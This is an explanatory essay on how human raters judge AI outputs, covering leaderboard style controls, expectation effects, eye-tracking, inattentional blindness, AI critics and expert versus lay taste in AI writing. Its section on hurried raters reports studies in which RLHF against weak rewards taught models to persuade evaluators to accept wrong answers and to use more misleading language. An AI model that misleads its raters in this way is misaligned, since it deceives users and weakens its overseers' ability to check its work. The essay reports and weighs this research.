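The experiment also suggests one reason raters have trouble judging qualities separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a model's answer to a different question. They rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although swapping the question can't make an answer false or inconsistent with itself. A bad first impression of an answer seems to have lowered the crowdworkers' ratings of its unrelated qualities.

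The 900 texts included some by people, such as professional news summaries. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3 percent of the human texts, compared with 4.2 to 6.9 percent for the four models in this experiment. The human texts may have had more errors. But the researchers carefully checked only the model outputs, so the models' errors may also have been harder to spot.

### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

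Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. In a post on separating style from substance, Arena describes adding style to this equation. In general form, the adjusted model is

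P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · z)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The vector z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in their use of headers, bold type and lists, and γ contains the weight of each difference, estimated from the votes. If two models are equally strong, but one writes longer answers and this adds 0.25 inside the brackets, that model will win about 56 percent of the votes. Without the style term, the leaderboard would rate it as stronger.

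LMSYS (2024) published the first adjusted rankings, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a tie for first place on hard prompts and lifted Llama 3.1 405B to third. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to votes on another arena. On that other arena, the weight on length was 0.169 in the first stage of voting and 0.394 in the second, compared with 0.249 in Arena's 2024 figures. The first-stage estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero, but the second was clearly positive, so raters still seem to prefer longer answers.

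Leaderboard operators keep finding more features to adjust for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for an answer's loading time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, introduced a control for emotional tone on Arena, where recent models seemed more expressive than older ones.

The trouble with such adjustments is that raters may prefer a longer answer for its length or because it says more, and the votes look the same in both cases. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, shows that the features are also hard to separate from each other. When the analysis included only formatting, bold type was associated with 20.4 percent higher odds of winning. Adding length and language reduced the figure to 11.0 percent. In an otherwise even contest, those odds would mean winning 54.6 and 52.6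 percent of the votes, respectively.

In the French data, removing the influence of formatting made the leaderboard agree slightly less with every capability test in the comparison and slightly more with Arena's preference rankings, though none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. If formatting only contaminated the votes, agreement with the capability tests should have risen. But a regression of this kind removes everything that formatting and votes have in common, including any votes that a well-laid-out answer earned by being more useful.

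*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is more critical of preference leaderboards, arguing that they measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users with typical queries. It cites findings that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best performer. This practice can inflate a model's rank, but it would do so whether voters responded to persuasion or quality.

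### What users hear beforehand

Some influences on a rating come from outside the output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, assigned each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each person first saw a page that named a model and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw an accurate page, a third a page for a stronger model from the same company, and a third a page for a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and make up funny acronyms.

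The page affected people's opinions of the model before they used it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average if the page oversold it, 5.33 if the page was accurate and 4.79 if the page undersold it. Over the three tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but a gap remained.

GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric. People with stronger models produced better work, with a standardised effect of 0.44, while the page made no detectable difference. The change in a person's opinion of the model was almost unrelated to the quality of their own work, with coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. It was much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50.

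Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure how users' expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because participants rated a named model after a session with it, whereas Arena's voters choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Hiding the names should remove most of the effect, unless voters recognise a model by its style, which the researchers acknowledge can happen. The finding applies more directly to a company that asks its staff how they like a tool it has just been promoting.

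The link between opinion and performance may also be stronger than it looks. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at only 0.30, about as weakly as the human raters agreed with each other, and that much noise can hide a modest relationship. The scores still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, as ordered by public rankings based on people's votes. Those rankings must therefore have tracked something besides persuasiveness, at least across gaps as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.

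### How people read AI text

Eye-tracking can show how people read a text before they score it. In *RtR-AI* (2025), a camera tracked the eyes of 13 people as they read passages by human authors and by AI. The AI passages were Microsoft Copilot's imitations of Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, as Brown (2025) explains in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing*. Readers' eyes paused more often but more briefly on the AI passages, a pattern the researchers associate with skimming. However, readers' pupils were slightly larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than for the originals, which usually suggests more effort or attention.

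The AI passages had shorter sentences and fewer long words than the originals. Readers' eyes might have moved the same way over human text written that plainly, so the study can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of simple prose. It also tested few readers and only one AI system, so it is weak evidence about AI text in general.

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports that studies have generally found AI-generated news more demanding to read than human news. In one experiment it describes, readers' eyes paused for longer on AI text. In another, readers could barely tell which articles came from AI, but a program could predict the source from their gaze and other bodily signals. People may therefore read the two kinds of text differently without noticing.

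In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles and used a program trained on eye-tracking data to predict how long people would take to read each version. The predicted time for a whole article fell by 1.19 percent because the rewrites were shorter, but the predicted time per word rose by 1.57 percent. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, though the words were easier to predict from context.

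These predicted differences are small. The time per word differed by 3.5 milliseconds, while the program's typical error for a text was 15 to 16 milliseconds. Averaging over hundreds of articles reduces random errors but leaves any systematic ones. The program learned from people reading *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedia entries, so using it here assumes that the same features slow readers down equally in AI text. The study didn't test this further assumption of measurement invariance.

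Even if AI text were easier to read, people wouldn't necessarily prefer it for that reason. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, tracked the eyes of 38 students as they read pairs of short texts by older models. Earlier judges were more likely to have preferred a text if the students' eyes went back over it more often, but less likely if their eyes rested on it for more time in total. Going back over a text could be a sign of difficulty or of interest, so these results don't simply show that people prefer easy reading.

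### When a cue belongs in the score

For many purposes, clear, confident and well-organised answers are better answers, and raters who reward them are not making a mistake. Someone putting a bed together needs instructions they can follow at a glance, and a patient gets little help from a doctor who hedges every sentence. The cautious models in the 2023 experiment made fewer factual errors, but they refused nearly a quarter of the requests.

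One way to test whether a cue should affect a score is to ask whether changing only that cue would improve the quality the score is meant to measure. Putting the oven temperature in bold makes a recipe easier to follow, so it should raise a score for ease of use. It shouldn't raise a score for accuracy, because bold type can't make the temperature correct. A score for overall helpfulness should give the bold type some credit, but no extra credit based on the assumption that whoever laid out the recipe so neatly must also have tested it.

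Clarity needs to be measured carefully because a text can feel clear and still give the reader the wrong idea. Saphra and colleagues point to machine translation researchers who had people answer comprehension questions about a translated text. On such a test, a translation counts as clear only if readers understand its meaning correctly.

The value of a confident tone depends on whether confident answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose two models give the same 100 answers, of which 75 are correct. The first states all of them with full confidence. The second is confident about 60, of which 57 are correct, and hedges on the other 40, of which 18 are correct. The second model is more useful, because readers can use its tone to decide which answers to check. But a rater who compares the models one answer at a time and likes confidence will favour the first model on the 40 questions where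 its confidence is least justified. The rater can't detect this from tone alone and has to check which answers are correct.

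## What happens when raters cannot check the work?

A rater who has forty seconds to score the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen and warfarin may not have time to check it. A rater with a free afternoon but no knowledge of pharmacology may not be able to tell a good source from a bad one. If the chatbot says it relied on a hospital's internal guidelines, even a pharmacist with a free afternoon can't look them up.

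Raters may lack the time, knowledge or access needed to check an output, and giving them one doesn't make up for lacking another. Raters who can't check must still give a number, so they have to rely on cues such as a confident tone.

### Looking straight at it

Even expert raters can miss evidence in plain view. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 didn't notice it. An eye-tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at the spot where it was.

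Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. People busy with one task often fail to see something obvious that isn't part of it. A review article, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, covers five such studies in radiology. In some of them, the unexpected object mattered medically, such as a large breast mass, whereas the radiologists who missed the gorilla had arguably still done what the researchers asked. The review also reports that once radiologists have found one abnormality in an image, they become less likely to notice another.

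Someone who rates a report or a program is also searching, mostly for the mistakes that people make. An editor might check a news summary for wrong dates and misspelt names but pass a quotation from an interview that never took place, because reporters seldom invent whole interviews. Drew and colleagues didn't study ratings of AI work, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a careful, skilled rater can still miss errors in places where people seldom make them.

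### Training against hurried raters

RLHF trains a model on human ratings, including ratings that miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. The study used two small models that are long out of date.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators judged outputs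 from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them.

The researchers tried three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests people wrote in a pilot study.

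| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns give the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on questions that both versions got wrong. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

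The evaluators put as much effort into the later version as the earlier one. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later one (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. This time correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the model had not been trained to write persuasive explanations. The trouble therefore seems to have come from the imperfect reward rather than from further training itself.

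It is unclear how far this result extends to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information it needed for about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models were never given the passages. Under those conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not assess whether it had, so the model could learn little beyond how to sound right.

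Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. This suggests that the original finding also depended on the choice of model. Wen and colleagues defended the limit on information as realistic for human evaluation, although their paper doesn't mention the limit.

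Chandna and colleagues' findings undermine the claim that standard training caused evaluators to accept more wrong answers. They don't cast doubt on the increase itself, which was measured after the model was trained, and the human evaluation wasn't repeated. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problems cut short, but they ran no new training. The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often RLHF misleads people, but better evidence about what happens when the reward is computed without access to the facts.

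Later work suggests a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80 percent. On one of the paper's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims, also became more common.

### When experts can't tell the plans apart

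More time wouldn't have helped the raters much in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked six AI models to plan a study that would use public gene activity data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Each model worked both with and without a package of medical research instructions and tools made by the researchers' employer. Two experts independently scored all 21 plans from 1 to 7 without knowing which model or method had produced them.

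Plans made with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality, and the other plans averaged 5.11. But the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average, which is more than the 0.39-point difference between the two averages.

To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the things rated:

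ICC = variance between plans / (variance between plans + variance between raters + remaining noise)

The ICC for a single expert's rating of overall quality was −0.15. It would be 1 if the experts agreed perfectly and the plans differed, and about 0 if the scores had nothing to do with which plan an expert was reading.

An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though a true share can't, because with two raters the estimate of the variance between plans equals the covariance of their scores. The covariance is negative when plans that one expert rates above their own average tend to fall slightly below the other expert's average. With only 21 plans, −0.15 is best read as no detectable agreement about which plans were better, not as a sign that the experts had opposite standards.

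The two experts' scores were fairly close despite the low ICC, typically differing by two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Both experts tended to give middling-to-good marks, and the ICC shows that the remaining differences between their scores didn't follow differences between the plans. Yao and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The rating form may have been poor, the experts may have needed training with shared examples, the quality of such plans may be truly ambiguous, or the plans may have been too similar for anyone to separate. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy, since better rater training won't help much if the plans are equally good.

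The experts judged how sound each plan looked, but nobody tested whether the genes it proposed predict anything in patients. No rating form could have made up for that. Yao and colleagues point out that a tidy, complete plan can rest on a biologically weak idea, and that a rougher one may contain a good lead. Four reviewers with general biomedical knowledge also rated the plans. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised the scores these reviewers gave by 1.68 points but left the experts' scores unchanged. This comparison rests on three plans, so it is little more than an anecdote, but it is what we would expect if the package mainly improved the presentation.

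### One criticism at a time

Experts can do better when the question is narrow and the evidence is at hand. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could open each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web.

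The scientists, who worked in the same subfield as the paper, judged whether each criticism was correct, then (if so) whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They could often settle the first question by checking the manuscript. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that lines 489 to 496 describe the paper's correction for this bias.

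Judging other criticisms required knowledge that isn't in the manuscript. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist called this irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. A rater from another field would probably have found the complaint reasonable.

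| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct points were important. The comparison isn't quite even, because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms and had to back each one with quotations, while the human reviewers wrote as many as they liked, in any form. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped them, since a reviewer limited to five points will presumably leave out typos.

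In their written comments, the scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics (45 comments), inspecting code (28) and showing technical depth (27). One scientist was impressed that a model had read the code at all, and admitted that they don't regularly do so themselves because it takes so long. The most common complaints were that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field accepts as normal (54 comments), made excessive demands (46), or reported something as missing that was in the paper (37).

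Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8 percent of the time, which looks much better than the result for the medical plans. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. The scientists called most criticisms correct, and two raters who do that agree about 80 percent of the time by chance. If both were equally strict, these figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about 36 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer another index, Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted when most ratings fall into one category. It was 0.82. The scientists evidently agreed that most of the criticisms were sound, but agreed much less about which ones were not.

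Agreement was lower, at 59.9 percent, on whether a criticism mattered. This is a broader judgement than correctness, and closer to the one the lung cancer experts had to make about a whole plan.

### What the system did on the way

Raters of AI agents often face the third limit, because the final output is only the last step in a long series of searches, commands and edits. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, a rater who has only the report can't tell whether it ran them. Human colleagues can make false reports too, but we can usually ask them later what they did and expect them to remember.

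Giving raters the whole record solves this problem but brings back the first one, because the records are long. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges of agents' work, annotators could see every step of a run, including what happened after the step in question. To save effort, however, they reviewed only runs in which an AI judge had already flagged an error. Their ratings can therefore show how many of the flags were right (precision), but they provide much less evidence of how many errors the judges missed (recall).

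### More time and better sources

The simplest remedy is to give raters more time, and there is some reason to think this helps. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, while evaluators with three minutes got over 40 percent of their judgements wrong even before the model was trained with RLHF. But the evaluators had a different job, since they also had to deal with a model's argument.

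Time alone often isn't enough for raters to check work well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors review code with planted bugs. The contractors, who also rated outputs for ChatGPT's training, had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per piece. An AI critic built on GPT-4 still caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

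The evidence for giving raters sources is more direct. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1 percent of the time, their majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the majority vote for just those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

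The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided individuals were right 69.3 percent of the time, and those who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3 percent of the time. Compared with unaided individuals, those who saw this evidence did better where the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3 percent against 71.3) and no worse where it was wrong.

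Also showing workers the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. The combined system reached 91.3 percent when it used a majority vote by workers who saw only the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

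The benefit didn't last into a later round, which used a more practised pool of workers. Unaided individuals reached 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. A company that tests its raters' tools only once could end up keeping tools that make its raters less accurate.

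### AI critics, and who checks them

An AI critic gives raters more help than a set of sources, because it points out errors in the output. McAleese and colleagues' critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and made fewer false reports. The model is old, and today's critics are certainly stronger, but the contractors' difficulties depend less on when the study was done.

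The critic also needs to be validated. Raters who can't judge a program may be no better at judging an obscure complaint about it, and a critic trained on their approval could learn to make complaints that merely sound expert. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs to address this problem. The contractor who had inserted a bug knew what it was and could check whether a critique mentioned it. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug to compare the critiques with.

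Planted errors may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's answers. Neither set includes natural errors that nobody has noticed yet. A critic's score on planted errors therefore measures how well it finds errors of that kind.

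Tests using this method show weaknesses in both machine and human checkers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the pooled reviews of different AI models matched only 56.7 percent of the errors planted in AI-generated work. Adding AI reviewers may help less than adding people, because AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. In Kim and colleagues' study, 20.9 percent of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3.4 percent of the pairs from two human reviewers.

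*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos, and experts who reviewed the output caught 44 percent of them. The experts also objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. Yet the planted errors had little influence on the experts' own ratings of the videos. The experts revised 21 percent of their ratings where the judge was wrong and 17 percent where it was right, so its correct output had little influence either.

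Raters' attitudes toward AI also seem to matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. The result is tentative because more than half of the participants didn't answer the questions about attitudes.

One way to reduce the experts' workload is to have AI systems check each other's criticisms first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method for mathematics in which one step identifies possible errors in a solution and a separate step tests whether each one is real. The aim is to discard bad solutions while losing very few good ones, so that experts read only what remains. Human experts confirmed some of the method's findings about mathematical papers. Much of this process is unnecessary for proofs that a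 computer can check line by line. Research plans and peer reviews have no such checker, so the second step needs to be validated as well as the first.

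## Why do experts and ordinary readers disagree about AI writing?

Poems and stories have no answer key, so researchers have to ask readers how good AI writing is. Different readers have given opposite answers. Porter and Machery (2024) found that ordinary Americans rated ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets. The same year, two other teams found that literary experts rated professional authors far above the AI models of the day.

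Porter and Machery gave 696 people the same ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets, such as Walt Whitman and Sylvia Plath. Readers scored each poem from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities, including how beautiful, moving and meaningful it was. The AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, doesn't treat the fourteen ratings as separate tests because they are so closely related.

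The AI poems were probably easier to understand. In a companion experiment, 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most. When asked why they thought a person or an AI had written a poem, they complained in 144 answers that a human poem didn't make sense, compared with 29 answers for the AI poems.

In two 2024 studies, experts rated fiction by human authors well above fiction by AI. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues summarised the plots of 12 *New Yorker* stories in a sentence each, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from every summary. Three experts, such as literary agents and professors of creative writing, read each story without knowing the author and applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, Claude's 30.0 percent and GPT-4's 27.9 percent. In *Pron vs Prompt*,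 six scholars, editors and writing teachers compared film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4, and strongly preferred Pron's.

All these models are now several generations old, but ordinary readers still like AI writing. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,600 people each read one of six short stories. Readers rated the three by ChatGPT higher for quality and found them more absorbing than the three by people. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated AI poems about as highly as human ones, or higher.

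The poetry study and the fiction studies differ in much more than their readers. Chaucer's six-hundred-year-old verse is hard for someone who seldom reads poetry, whereas the experts' human texts were contemporary fiction. The choice of human texts matters too, and recruiting hundreds of readers can't make up for using only five or six texts. Porter and Machery, for example, avoided each poet's ten most popular poems. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about a *New York Times* quiz that compares human and AI writing, points out that an AI model picked the human passages.

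### A formula for each reader

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) tries to explain the conflict by working out what each reader looks for. It pools five datasets with 1,471 short texts and 101 readers.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | 61 film synopses from public databases | 61 by a small fine-tuned model | AI preferred in 57.6% of comparisons |
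| 10 crowdworkers | 96 stories written to short prompts | 960 by older systems such as GPT-2 | Human stories scored higher on every criterion |
| 10 creative writing students | 5 comic stories | 60 by 12 chatbots | AI preferred in 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | 60 synopses by Patricio Pron | 120 by GPT-4 | AI preferred in 13.1% |
| 7 literary experts | 12 *New Yorker* stories | 36 by three chatbots | AI preferred in 2.2% |

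The crowdworkers' judgments show that lay readers don't always prefer AI writing, at least when the AI is as weak as GPT-2. The creative writing students' low figure combines 12 chatbots, but the best of them, GPT-4, outscored the human writers on most qualities.

Marco and colleagues used software to measure 17 features of each text, including sentence length, reading difficulty, range of vocabulary, spread of topics and swings in mood. They start from the idea that a reader's score is a sum in which each feature counts according to how much that reader cares about it:

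U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here U is the reader's score for a text, each x is a feature of the text, and each w is the weight the reader gives that feature.

Suppose readers judge stories on only two features, and story A has a readability of 9 and a thematic depth of 4, while story B has 5 and 8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and depth a weight of 0.3 scores A at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5 and B at 5.9. A reader who reverses those weights scores A at 5.5 and B at 7.1. The two readers rank the stories in opposite orders even though they agree on how readable and how deep each one is.

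The result then depends on who is on the panel. If three of four readers care mainly about readability, A wins with an average score of 7.0 to B's 6.2. If three of the four care mainly about depth, B wins with 6.8 to A's 6.0. This example has no true score, so neither average is more accurate than the other.

Real readers' preferences fit the formula less closely. Marco and colleagues turned each reader's ratings into pairs of texts and trained a separate program for each reader to predict, from differences in the 17 features, which text that reader had rated higher. They tried logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the one above, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture features that matter only in combination. The random forest predicted unseen pairs better. The paper shows the accuracy scores only in a chart. Also, predicting unseen pairs is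 easier than predicting unseen stories if the same story can appear in both training and test pairs.

The researchers then recorded how much each feature contributed to each reader's predictions and used a clustering program to sort the readers into two groups. The program had no information about who was an expert, but it put most of the lay readers in one group and most of the experts in the other. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most in the mainly lay group, while variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood mattered most in the mainly expert group. The creative writing students were divided between the two.

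Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their features miss a lot, such as references to other books, and that a correlation doesn't reveal what caused a preference. The lay readers and the experts also never read the same texts, so the clusters may reflect differences between the datasets as much as differences between the readers. For example, the *New Yorker* stories were gloomier than the AI stories, with an average sentiment of −0.12 compared with 0.23 to 0.74 for the three chatbots. An expert who preferred the *New Yorker* stories purely for their plots would therefore look like someone who cared about mood.

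### When both groups read the same passages

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, avoided this problem by giving experts and general readers the same pairs of passages. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions. Three of the experts and five of the 131 general readers then chose the better passage in each pair, without knowing that any of the passages came from AI. No expert judged their own work.

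The researchers also gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison.

| AI passages | Pairs where experts preferred AI | Pairs where general readers preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written from instructions and examples | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Written after fine-tuning on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The disagreement was real, since it appeared even when both groups read the same pages, but it shrank a great deal after the AI was fine-tuned. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) analysed the same kind of comparison with 516 general readers and still found a gap. After fine-tuning, an expert had an estimated 58 percent chance of choosing the AI passage, and a general reader 70 percent. Both papers rely on 28 experts with the same training, so they shouldn't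 count as two independent findings about experts.

The experts seem to have disliked something in the text itself. Before fine-tuning, an AI detector identified 97 percent of the AI passages, and the higher a passage scored as AI-written, the less the experts liked it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers. After fine-tuning, the detector identified only 3 percent. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for about 16 percent of the experts' aversion, so most of it remains unexplained. Some experts may simply have recognised a chatbot's style and rated the passages lower for it.

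Professionals don't always prefer human scripts. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared AI and human scripts of the same 15 episodes. They chose the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with 7 ties, but the professional screenwriter among them preferred the AI script for 9 of the 15 episodes.

Passages of 450 words can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot, and they may make AI writing seem better than it is. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction read 8,000-word book excerpts in both a human and an AI translation, and preferred the human one. Translation differs from original writing, so this is only a hint that longer samples would bring ordinary readers' judgments closer to those of the experts.

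### Seeing more or wanting something else

Experts may disagree with other readers because they notice things those readers miss, as David Hume believed of practised critics. Or the two groups may notice much the same things but want different ones. The formula for a reader's score can represent either explanation. Suppose someone has the weights of the reader who prefers depth, 0.3 and 0.7, but misses part of what story B does with its themes and rates its depth 5 instead of 8. This reader gives B only 5.0 and so prefers A, at 5.5. A reader who wanted an easy read would also choose A, so the choice alone can't distinguish the two readers.

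Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked both groups to justify each choice. General readers tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and called them moving without explaining why. Experts wrote longer justifications, quoted particular lines more often, and discussed how the narrator's point of view shaped the meaning. Two experts reading the same pair often picked out the same image or fault.

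But a shorter explanation doesn't prove that someone saw less. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so this reader had noticed an important feature of the style and disliked it. Readability mattered to one of the expert writers too, who admitted to having looked mainly for that after learning that they had preferred AI passages.

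Clichés show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Someone who has read a thousand short stories recognises a stock phrase, while a newcomer may find it fresh and enjoy it. The expert knows something the newcomer doesn't, but the newcomer's enjoyment isn't necessarily a mistake.

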